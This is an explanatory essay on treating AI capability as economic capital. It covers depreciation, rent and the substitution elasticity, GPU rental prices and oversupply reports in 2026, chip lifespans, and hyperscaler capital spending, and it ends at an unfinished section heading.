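# Intelligence as Capital: The Race to Acquire AI Capability and What Follows from It

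## What does it mean to call AI capability a form of capital?

AI capability is the ability to get useful cognitive work out of AI systems, such as drafting a contract, finding a fault in a program or planning an experiment. It requires trained models, the computing power to run them, and the means to build better ones. Some economists, companies and governments now treat this ability as a productive asset that a firm or a state can own, rent out, hoard or lose, much as earlier generations treated farmland, coal and looms. How well the comparison works depends partly on how one defines capital, but more on how one defines AI capability, since the phrase covers several assets with quite different economics.

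### Land, labour and capital

Economists traditionally divide the inputs to production, called factors, into land, labour and capital. Land means natural resources, such as soil, ore or a site beside a harbour. Labour is human work. Capital is anything people have made in order to produce something else. In a barber's shop, the barber's hours are labour, the ground under the shop is land, and the chair and scissors are capital. Trammell and Patel (2025) give the chair and scissors as examples in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, but they use "capital" more loosely for everything productive besides labour. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets, and the labour share is the part that goes to workers. Trammell and Patel say the capital share in rich countries has historically been between 20 and 40 per cent.

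Capital wears out or goes out of date, and economists call the loss depreciation. The usual bookkeeping is

*K*ₜ = (1 − δ) *K*ₜ₋₁ + *I*ₜ

where *K* is the stock of capital, *I* is the year's new investment and δ is the fraction that disappears each year. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, set δ for AI at 15.6 per cent, a figure they took from an earlier study. At that rate a stock that nobody replenishes shrinks to about 43 per cent of its size in five years. This may be too gentle for the models themselves. A model is a file, and files do not wear out, but a model loses value whenever somebody else offers the same work for less. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that the price of AI output at a fixed level of performance has been falling by about 94 per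 cent a year, so that a buyer pays roughly a sixteenth of last year's price for equivalent work.

Economic rent, unlike the rent a tenant pays, is income an asset earns above what is necessary to bring it into use, and it persists because supply cannot grow. Trammell and Patel picture a desert where a small group owns all the oases and earns a high income from the water. If nobody can dig another oasis, the extra income is economic rent and may last indefinitely. If digging is possible but slow, it is quasi-rent, because the high price of water leads people to dig and the extra income disappears once the new oases fill. Since people can manufacture more chips, given time, it matters a good deal whether an AI owner is collecting economic rent or quasi-rent.

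Goods also differ in whether many people can use them at the same time. A loaf of bread is rival, because if one person eats it nobody else can. A recipe for bread is non-rival, because any number of bakers can follow it at once without stopping its author from using it, though the author may lose customers. The author can still keep the recipe secret, so a non-rival good is not necessarily available to everyone. In AI, an hour on a chip is like the loaf and a trained model is like the recipe.

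The last idea is substitution. Hammers and hands are complements. A third hammer adds little for somebody with two hands, while a pair of hands becomes more valuable where hammers are plentiful. Butter and margarine are substitutes. Economists measure where capital and labour fall on this scale with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes one per cent dearer relative to capital. If σ is constant and each factor earns what its last unit adds to output, then capital's income relative to labour's moves in proportion to

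(*K*/*L*)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose capital takes 30 per cent of income and the amount of capital per worker doubles. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 0.5, capital's share drops to about 18 per cent, because the added supply sharply lowers the return on capital. If σ is 2, the share rises to about 38 per cent, and if σ is exactly 1, it doesn't change. Much of the disagreement over AI as capital is at root about the value of σ.

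### From chips to paid work

In Korinek and McKelvey's scheme, AI production starts with chips and electricity, which together provide compute, the computing power that AI needs. Analysts often count compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the rated performance of a single Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. Developers divide their compute between training, which builds models, and inference, which runs the finished ones.

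The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a series of stages. Developers first collect text, images and other data, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into a form that a model can learn from. The model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. In the next stage, pre-training, the model predicts a missing piece of the data, such as the next word in a sentence. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Over billions or trillions of examples, the weights come to encode grammar, facts and ways of solving problems. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

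Pre-training produces a general base model, which developers refine in post-training. They show it specialised examples and reward good answers, as judged by human preferences or by automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical result is correct. Finally, engineers connect the model to other software, including filters, web access and tools that let it work through a task in several steps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, acquiring the resources to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers are needed throughout to decide which data, network designs and training methods to try, because most candidates are not worth the expense of a full-sized run.

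The finished model makes money through inference. Suppose a law firm wants a summary of a long lease. Its software sends the text to a data centre, where a program splits it into tokens, which are roughly word fragments. Chips that hold the model's weights in memory compute the reply one token at a time, and the provider charges per million tokens. Every token uses some chip time and electricity. Newer "reasoning" models also generate tokens for intermediate steps before they answer. The same weights can therefore do better work with more compute, which makes it awkward to say that the capability sits in the weights.

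### Three assets under one name

The weights are the most portable part because they are just a list of numbers. Anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost, and one person's use doesn't limit anyone else's. Some developers let anyone download and run their weights (open-weight models), while others keep them secret and sell only access. Korinek and McKelvey call the stock that training builds up "model capital" and treat it as an intangible asset, like the results of other research and development.

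Running capacity consists of chips, data centres and power, and it is rival, because a chip that is answering a customer cannot run an experiment at the same time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, enough electricity for about 1.5 million average American homes. Epoch AI converts that to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. It also reports that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly equally between research and serving customers.

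The ability to build the next model is also a form of capital, made up of research compute, skilled staff and know-how. It is easy to underrate because public attention goes to the big training run that produces a named model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs behind released models and the rest to experiments, generating artificial training data and other research. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they put the final runs at about 23 and 12 per cent. Three companies make a small sample, and these are shares of spending rather than of calculations performed, but all three spent most of the money on learning what works.

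Anthropic, for example, owns the weights of its model Claude but very little of the hardware, and rents most of its running capacity from cloud companies. If it lost that rented capacity, it would still have Claude but no means of serving it to customers. Cloud companies also sell access to Claude on their own platforms. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* records that Anthropic books all the revenue from these sales, pays for the compute, and also gives the cloud companies a share of the revenue, yet may be unable to move those chips to research. OpenAI, under its arrangement before 2026, booked only 20 per cent of such revenue and did not pay for the compute. Two companies that own comparable weights can thus have quite different claims on the income from running them.

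If a thief copies Claude's weights, Anthropic still has them and can go on serving every customer, but it loses exclusivity. The thief has a working model but needs a fleet of chips to do much with it, and the copy starts to go out of date at once because it comes without the team that would make its successor. Someone who seizes a data centre, by contrast, gains exactly the machines the owner loses. Know-how leaks partially, as staff change employers, papers and rumours circulate, and competitors train their own models on a better model's answers, a practice called distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. This gave MiniMax a large sample of what the weights produce without the weights themselves, and presumably let it skip some of the experiments that Anthropic had paid for.

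Writers on the economics of AI often fail to distinguish model weights, which are cheap to copy, from the capacity to run them, which is limited by chips. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, argues that AI differs from ordinary capital because copies are cheap and a trained model can serve millions of users at minimal extra cost, without the physical limits of a conventional machine. That is true of the weights, but *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, which would be unlikely if serving another user cost almost nothing. Better software lets each chip do more work, but chips still set the limit. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026, the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while compute had grown 2.6-fold.

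### Who treats AI as capital

When growth economists call AI a form of capital, they mean that it is a separate input in the function they use to model a country's output. Luduvice and Pinheiro trace the practice of modelling automation as capital that takes over workers' tasks to a 1998 paper by Joseph Zeira. Their own function combines AI capital with buildings and other structures, equipment, workers with a college degree and workers without one. They estimate that the stock of AI capital grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, in 2019 dollars and adjusted for better chips. Even then, it was worth less than 5 per cent of the stock of structures. The series is rough because it starts from zero in 2012 and relies on investment figures that count money flowing into AI companies rather than purchases of machines.

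Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, also separates AI capital from physical capital. In that model, AI capital replaces workers in some tasks but complements labour overall. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, go further and divide the whole economy into two sectors, one for "intelligence" tasks, which people can perform remotely, and one for physical tasks. Each sector has its own kind of capital, and workers move between them. Kording and Marinescu separate the two kinds of capital because AI capital has been getting cheaper far faster than any physical machine, and a model that averaged them would obscure this difference.

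Other writers use the comparison more freely. In the United Nations University's *From Gold and Grain to Petabytes and Petaflops* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala argues that data and computing now shape the power of nations as oil did in the twentieth century. Drawing on Yilei Shao's "silicon economics", he adds compute, connectivity and code to land, labour and capital as factors of production. Elsewhere in the essay, he calls data capital and computing power labour, so his categories are inconsistent. The analogy helps explain why a government might worry about access, but it is loose as economics. Oil is used up when it is burned and land is not manufactured, whereas chips are manufactured, run for years and then need replacing.

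### The modest claim and the strong claim

People who call AI capital may mean either of two things. The more modest claim is that AI is one more productive asset, like lorries or accounting software. Firms invest in it, it raises output, and it depreciates. The statisticians who write the rules for measuring national income already accept this claim. According to the OECD's *Investment*, the 2025 revision of those rules explicitly includes AI systems in software, which counts as a fixed asset. There is no standard definition of AI investment yet, and the spending is recorded under computer hardware, software and databases, and research and development. These categories correspond fairly well to the capacity to run models, the model weights, and the ability to build the next model, respectively.

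Luduvice and Pinheiro offer some evidence that AI is still capital in this modest sense. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and the combination of skilled workers and equipment is about 0.89, just below 1, which makes them weak complements. They also estimate that AI has a weight of only about 2.4 per cent in production. However, they lacked a long enough data series on AI chips and used computers and peripherals in general as a proxy, so their estimates probably reflect decades of ordinary computing as much as present AI models.

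The strong claim is that AI can replace human labour in general, so its owners will be rich and powerful while everyone else will have little to sell. Trammell and Patel explain why the generality matters. Two private firms grow 60 to 80 per cent of America's carrots, but this hardly affects inequality because carrots bring in a tiny part of national income. Concentrated ownership of AI would likewise matter little if AI stayed a small input. If it became a true substitute for labour, they argue, then without heavy redistribution nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were wealthiest at the time of the change, or to their heirs. They do not think capital has been such a substitute so far, and cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States.

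Past estimates are of limited use here because the strong claim is that AI breaks the pattern they describe. Korinek and McKelvey argue that the effect of better semiconductors and free internet services was limited because people had to spend time and attention using them, and that AI is the first fast-improving technology that could plausibly be productive without that human input. Kording and Marinescu argue that physical work would still be a bottleneck. Better teaching materials help only so far without a teacher and a classroom, and a better recipe still needs a cook. If intelligence and physical work are complements, extra intelligence adds less and less, however cheap it becomes. But their conclusion depends on an elasticity borrowed from studies of capital and labour in manufacturing, and nobody has measured the elasticity between intelligence and physical work. The conclusion would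 also be weaker if robots could do the cook's job.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives the strong claim its cleanest mathematical form. The amount of any type of work ω that gets done is

*X*(ω) = *L*(ω) + *Q*(ω)/α(ω)

where *L* is human labour, *Q* is compute, and α is the quantity of compute it takes to do what one unit of human labour does. For work that machines cannot do at all, α is infinite. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, in this model, that α has become finite for every kind of work, physical work included. Restrepo then assumes that compute keeps growing without limit while the human workforce does not. Compute ends up doing everything that growth depends on, and its share of income approaches 100 per cent, with consequences for wages that depend on how much compute it takes to replace a person.

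That end point is a long way off in terms of computing power. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵, so OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 was equivalent to roughly 1,700 to 170,000 brains. The comparison is crude. The brain estimates alone span a factor of a hundred, and the calculation ignores how efficiently brains and chips use their operations. But even the higher figure is far below the billions of people in the human workforce.

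Restrepo also distinguishes AGI from compute. AGI is a recipe for turning compute into work, and compute is the finite input. Payments to workers and to compute use up all of output, so the recipe earns nothing. This follows from assuming perfect competition, in which everybody can use the recipe. A developer that owns weights and rents its chips, as Anthropic and OpenAI largely do, is betting instead that it can keep its recipe better than everybody else's for long enough to charge for it.

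## Is AI capability scarce in the way land or energy is?

An owner of farmland can collect rent for generations because nobody can make much more of it. Owners of AI capability are in a weaker position because people can make more chips and copy model weights, though how weak depends on what they own. The part of the business most like land is probably a data center site with permission to build and a working connection to the electricity grid.

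### Four tests

How long an asset can earn rent depends on whether its supply can grow, whether it lasts, whether one use excludes another, and whether buyers can switch to something else.

| | Can supply grow? | Does it last? | Does one use exclude another? | Are there substitutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes, by tens of per cent a year | Several years, though analysts dispute how many | Yes | Older chips, other makers' chips, more efficient software |
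| Model weights | Copies are almost free, but a better model is expensive | The file lasts, but loses value within months | No | Competing models, including open-weight ones |
| Farmland | Hardly | Indefinitely, with care | Yes | Few, though fertiliser and better seed stretch it |
| Oil | Slowly, from finite reserves | Until someone burns it | Yes | Gas, coal or electricity for many uses |

The supply of AI chips is growing far faster than the supply of natural resources such as oil. *AI*, a newsletter post on the chip-rental market (Parekh, 2026), reports a June 2026 JPMorgan estimate that chip shipments would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. Computing power is growing even faster, because each generation of chips does more work than the last. World oil output, by comparison, rarely grows more than a few per cent in a year.

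Computing time, unlike oil, also can't be stored. An oil owner who expects a higher price can leave the oil in the ground and sell it later. An hour when a chip sits idle is lost, like a night when a hotel room is empty, and the chip ages in the meantime. Hoarding chips therefore makes little sense unless the owner plans to run them later or wants to stop a competitor from running them.

A model's weights are scarce only because their owner keeps them secret and stays ahead of other developers. Customers can often switch to a competing model by changing a few lines of code. A lead can be very valuable while it lasts, but the developer, unlike a landowner, has to keep paying for new models to maintain it.

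### How an outdated chip can earn rent

Two centuries ago the economist David Ricardo explained farm rents by comparing good fields with poor ones. The cost of growing grain on the worst field in use set the price of grain, and the owners of better fields kept the difference. The same reasoning applies to chips of different ages.

Suppose a new chip does 3 units of work an hour, an old one does 1, and each costs $1 an hour to run. If customers pay $1 a unit, the old chip just covers its running cost, while the new one earns $2 an hour after running costs. If demand then lifts the price to $2 a unit, the old chip earns $1 an hour and the new one $5. The old chip does the same work as before, but its owner gains because nobody can yet supply enough new chips.

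Now suppose that building a new chip costs $2 per hour of its working life. At $2 a unit, a new chip earns $5 an hour, so companies order more of them and the price falls. It stops falling at $1 a unit, where a new chip earns only the $2 an hour that repays its construction and the old chip again earns nothing. If manufacturers later cut the cost of building the same chip to 80 cents an hour, the price can fall to 60 cents a unit. The old chip would then lose 40 cents for every hour it ran, so its owner would switch it off.

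The extra income in this example is quasi-rent, which lasts as long as it takes to build new chips and find a place with power to run them. The example also shows how an old chip can go from profitable to worthless without any change to the chip itself.

### Chip rents in 2026

Nvidia's A100 dates from 2020 and its H100 from 2022. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. The B200 and B300 belong to the newer Blackwell generation, and the GB300 is a system that combines B300 chips with Nvidia's general-purpose processors. Customers rent these chips from hyperscalers or from neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. They can rent on demand, paying by the hour and leaving at any time, or sign contracts that run from a few months to five years.

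The H100 rental market has no standard price, as CF Benchmarks (2026), a provider of financial indices, said in July when it set out the method for a new index of on-demand rents. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put an index of completed neocloud rentals at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price at $3.53. Comparing an advertised price from one month with a completed deal from another can easily suggest a rise or fall that never happened.

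The rent on a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40 per cent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). The chip was more than three years old by then, and most observers had expected the newer Blackwell chips to make it much cheaper. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers every month and checks their answers against real transactions. It arranges some of those transactions itself, which gives it close knowledge of the market but also a business interest in it.

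The same firm's other H100 index hardly moved, going from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly average of prices from many clouds, with more weight on the hyperscalers, blended with the firm's contract survey. The index probably stayed flat because on-demand providers post a price and leave it alone for long periods, so extra demand fills the machines before it changes the price. From February the index page listed on-demand H100s as sold out, a shortage that the composite price did not show.

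Rental prices rose more for newer chips. Tunguz, a venture investor, noted on his blog that the B200 went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later on Ornn's chip-rental index. The index uses only completed transactions, according to Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*. Tunguz connects the jumps to major model releases. He may be right, but releases were so frequent that almost any jump would have fallen near one. According to SemiAnalysis, whose explanation is fuller, coding agents and image and video generation increased demand, while AI developers renewed the leases on their old clusters, which kept those chips off the market.

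Rents were still rising in the autumn. The completed-rental index for the H100 rose 4.6 per cent in the 30 days to mid-October. Silicon Data, another price tracker, found that the average B200 spot rent was 28 per cent higher in November than in May, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news item. Over the same period, rents rose 22 per cent on 12-month contracts and 14 per cent on 24-month contracts.

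### The oversupply reports of November

At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". It reported that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks, according to a summary by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). The summary also quotes Eugene Cheah, head of Featherless AI, who had just leased B200s and B300s for three to five years at 20 per cent below October's average.

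SpaceX, which develops the Grok models and also rents out chips, had already cut its price for small Blackwell clusters. Parekh puts the cut at 20 to 35 per cent, from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. Small tenants then paid roughly what Anthropic and Google were already paying. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis then recorded a 10 per cent fall in B300 and GB300 contract rents for November, the first monthly fall on record for most contract types.

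Other figures for the same weeks mostly rose. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives weekly price changes for four chips, three of them increases, from an unnamed index.

| What the figure measures | Chip | Period | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year contracts | Some of the newest Nvidia chips | A few weeks to late November | −30 to −40% | 财联社 |
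| Completed rentals (Ornn) | B300 | Mid-October to late November | −24% | Parekh |
| Contracts (SemiAnalysis) | B300, GB300 | October to November | −10% | 华尔街见闻 |
| On-demand rentals (Ornn) | B200 | 8 to 24 November | −8.8% | 财联社 |
| Implied rent | B300 | Week to 28 November | −5.7% | EconoTimes |
| Implied rent | H100 | Week to 28 November | +2.1% | EconoTimes |
| Implied rent | B200 | Week to 28 November | +4.7% | EconoTimes |
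| Implied rent | H200 | Week to 28 November | +14.7% | EconoTimes |
| Spot rent (Silicon Data) | B200 | May to November | +28% | 钛媒体 |

Most of these figures are compatible, because a price can fall for two weeks, recover a little in the third and still be far above its level in May. The B300's price fell on every measure that covers it, so the decline is fairly certain, though any estimate of its size from 6 to 24 per cent is defensible, depending on the dates and the type of rental. The 30 to 40 per cent figure is the least certain because it concerns individual long contracts, which differ in size, start date and terms. The B200's rent had fallen from its peak, but Parekh still puts it 48 per cent higher than in late August. The H100's price shows no sign of a slump.

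Cluster size matters too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded to the SemiAnalysis figures by saying that rents were still climbing steeply for large clusters with fast internal networks, and were falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips. SpaceX has an obvious interest in saying so, but it was also publicly looking for GB300s to rent, which gave it a reason to prefer low prices.

New supply explains much of the fall. For most of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻, AI developers and hyperscalers had reserved nearly all new chips under contracts of up to five years, leaving few for shorter leases. Then an Nvidia programme with several neoclouds began to add more than 600 megawatts, mostly for leases of one to three years. New American export rules also put about 300 megawatts that had been rented to foreign customers back on the market. By SemiAnalysis's rule of thumb, 50 megawatts supports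 about 24,000 of the newest Nvidia chips, so 900 megawatts would support about 430,000, or under 3 per cent of the AI chips that JPMorgan expected makers to ship in 2026. Even an addition this small can move the price sharply when so few chips are available to rent.

There are also hints of weaker demand. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say that some start-ups rented more than they could use. Parekh reports that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX then offered for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 per cent below the going rate. Anthropic may simply have been moving to better chips. We can't tell from a few weeks of prices whether the surplus will last, but a reversal this fast is to be expected of quasi-rent and would be very odd for land.

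### How fast do chips lose value?

Companies that buy chips spread the cost over the years they expect to use them. Many choose five or six years, and the choice has a large effect on reported profit. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* gives a median asking price of about $40,000 per chip for a new H100 server. Spread evenly, that is roughly $6,700 a year over six years or $13,300 a year over three. At the October 2025 rent of $1.70 an hour, an H100 that was never idle brought in about $14,900 a year before the costs of power, space and staff. The owner could look quite profitable on the six-year schedule but would probably report a loss on the three-year one.

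Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (December 2025) argues for a shorter life. Nvidia had argued that chips pass down a chain of users, from training to inference and then to general scientific computing, so an old chip always finds a buyer. The Princeton note replies that there are too few buyers at the lower end, that a new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months, and that new chips do more work per watt. Where power is limited, an old chip can be profitable and still not worth keeping. In the example above, with work at $2 a unit, the old chip earns $1 an hour in a slot where a new one would earn $5, or $3 after its construction cost.

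As evidence, the note says H100 rents had fallen by about 70 per cent from a peak above $8 an hour, and that providers were charging little more than their operating costs. The first figure depends heavily on the choice of price series. In SemiAnalysis's contract data, the middle of the range for a one-year H100 lease fell from about $3.05 an hour in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, a drop of 44 per cent. The high peaks come from the on-demand market during an earlier shortage, and few customers would have paid them for a whole year. The second claim also looks too strong. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws less than two kilowatts, which costs under 20 cents an hour at a typical industrial price, while the note itself puts the H100 rent at $2.10. For operating costs to come close to that rent, space, staff and networking would have to cost many times as much as the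 electricity.

Prices then moved against the sceptics. By March 2026 the one-year H100 rent was back to about its level in the second quarter of 2024. SemiAnalysis heard of owners renewing leases at the same rate as two or three years earlier, and of some H100 contracts that now run through 2028. Hashrate Index found refurbished H100 servers listed at 76 per cent of the new price, although they may sell for less. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that lenders to CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, agreed to a six-year schedule and assumed that the chips would be worth nothing afterwards.

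A working life of two or three years is therefore wrong for the H100, and six years is now plausible. But the H100 kept its value because new chips were scarce, so it is little guide to how chips will hold their value when new ones are plentiful. In that case, the Princeton argument about power and new generations still holds. Someone who bought B300s in 2026 also has more at risk than someone who bought H100s in 2023, because they paid more per chip and the rent started to fall within the year.

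The prices of long contracts are a rough guide to how long buyers and sellers expect scarcity to last. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared what data-centre companies earn per megawatt. Contracts of three to six months earned about $40 million a year, recent three-year contracts more than $20 million, and five-year contracts between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. Building a megawatt cost $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year when spread over five years, so most of the excess over building costs disappears when the buyer commits for five years. Part of the drop is a discount for certainty, since a long contract helps the seller borrow cheaply, and the contracts were not all signed at the same time. In April, when the shortage was worse, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some buyers were paying more than the current rate to secure future chips.

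### What slows new supply

Memory was one of the first constraints in 2026. SemiAnalysis calculated that first-quarter contract prices for two common types were about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost, and some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned projects as a result. Memory makers can shift existing production lines between products within months, but a new factory usually takes two or three years to reach full output. The same is true of factories that make the most advanced processors. SemiAnalysis also found capacity tight at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of these processors.

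The price gap between the H200 and the H100 may give some idea of what memory is worth, since the two chips have much the same processor and differ mainly in memory. In late November EconoTimes put the H200's rental price at $6.88 an hour, against $2.95 for the H100. That gap looks too large for memory alone to explain. The price index also jumped by 14.7 per cent in a week, so it probably rests on few deals.

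After manufacture, the processor and its memory go through advanced packaging, which mounts them side by side on a common base so that data can pass between them quickly. Packaging lines need specialised equipment but are simpler than chip factories, and a manufacturer can generally add them in a year or two. Finished servers then need a data centre with a power supply. According to a post on CFA UK's forum for investment professionals, grid connections, permits and construction can take years, and more money does not always speed them up. A data-centre building may take one or two years. A large grid connection can take longer if the utility first has to build new lines or substations.

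Unsold servers can pile up while running capacity remains short, because a server is useless without a powered site. 财联社 lists construction bottlenecks and higher borrowing costs among the reasons AI companies' demand for Nvidia chips had cooled. A shortage of sites can therefore lower the price of chips while raising the rent on chips that are already running. It cannot explain the falling rents on running clusters. The new supply is a better explanation for those.

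The duration of local opposition is harder to estimate than that of the other constraints. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents elsewhere cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) expects such resistance to make AI more expensive to provide.

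At first, local refusals probably move projects rather than stop them, since a developer that loses a vote in one town can apply in another. But if refusals spread, owners of sites that already have permission and power would have something competitors could not reproduce by spending more. Their income would then be closer to economic rent than any income a chip owner can expect, at least until voters or legislators changed the rules.

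### Cheaper answers and dearer chips

While chip rents were rising, AI output was getting cheaper. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by 94 per cent a year. Most token-price indices do not hold performance fixed. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, for example, blends the prices of leading and open-weight models into one figure per million tokens. Such an average can fall because each model gets cheaper or because customers move to cheaper models, and it can rise if they move to better ones.

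The best models fell in price in late 2026, even though they have the fewest substitutes. Parekh reports that Anthropic's token prices fell by 49 per cent between late August and late November, while B200 rents rose by 48 per cent. Phillips attributes the general fall in token prices to cheap open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. The best models still cost more than the rest.

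A chip's hourly income from inference is the number of tokens it produces times the price per token. If the price halves, the chip has to produce twice as many tokens to earn the same amount. Software improves, but by Epoch AI's figures, the number of agents that a given amount of compute could run rose only about 1.8-fold in a year, so it is unlikely to have doubled in three months. Developers who rented at the going rate were therefore probably earning less on each chip-hour while paying more for it. Many developers had older contracts that protected them from the higher rates, and some rented chips for research, where the value of the next model matters more than today's token price.

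Phillips concludes that the industry's costs exceed what it can charge and that the gap is widening. Two price indices alone cannot establish that, because they leave out how many tokens a chip produces and how much customers buy. He has some evidence on customer purchases from Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business-payments company Ramp, who told him that the companies that use AI most were slowing their spending fastest because a fairly cheap model now did much of their work. Revenue falls when a price halves and customers buy less than twice as much, even if usage grows.

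A lower price per token may not lower the bill for a finished piece of work, because reasoning models use extra tokens and an agent may work for hours. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, said in the spring that it had used billions of tokens in a week at an average of about $5 per million, which comes to at least $10,000. The firm considered the time saved to be worth far more.

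## How much is being spent on AI capability, and can it be earned back?

The four largest builders of data centres expect to spend more than $700 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models account for much of the computing in those data centres, together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter. This comparison overstates the gap a little, because the builders also earn money from ordinary cloud computing, advertising and software, but the gap still needs explaining.

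### Five ways to buy AI capability

Building a data centre is usually the most expensive way to get computing capacity. Parekh reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend $50 billion with Fluidstack, a data-centre developer, on sites in Texas and New York, and that a gigawatt of AI capacity generally costs at least that much. Renting is quicker. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, or up to $45 billion in all. Either company can cancel with 90 days' notice, so the agreement commits Anthropic to less than $4 billion at any one time.

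A developer can also hire people who know how to build models. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years. Anthropic's SpaceX contract costs that much every six days. OpenAI's research compute bill for 2024 was $5 billion, so a researcher who could cut such a budget by 5 per cent would save $250 million in a year. Companies also buy whole teams. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work.

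The cheapest way to acquire AI capability is to pay for access to someone else's model. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple was planning to pay Google about $1 billion a year to use a version of Google's Gemini model in Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Apple would avoid most of the cost of building such a model, but it would not own the model when the contract ended.

### What the hyperscalers spend

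The combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent on a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). That was 84 per cent of what they spent in the whole of 2024, which implies about $250 billion for that year. Their quarterly reports add up to roughly $410 billion for 2025, and their forecasts for 2026 total $720–740 billion. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

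These totals cover whole companies, so they overstate spending on AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, and much of the rest presumably went on warehouses and delivery. But the totals also leave out other big spenders. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, adds Oracle and SpaceX to the four and finds that the six companies were spending at an annual rate of $1 trillion.

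Klein also calculates that business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings was equivalent to 2.5 per cent of US output in the third quarter, against an average of 1.3 per cent from 2009 to 2024. The difference, about 1.2 per cent of output, is a reasonable first estimate of what AI has added to this spending. Output itself didn't necessarily rise by that much, because the United States imports a lot of the equipment.

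Until recently the hyperscalers could easily pay for all this themselves. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) at $62.4 billion over the twelve months to September, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. The annual total was still positive, but in the third quarter Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they brought in. A European fine and a build-up of its own chips for sale contributed to Google's $9.1 billion shortfall.

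### Promises to buy compute

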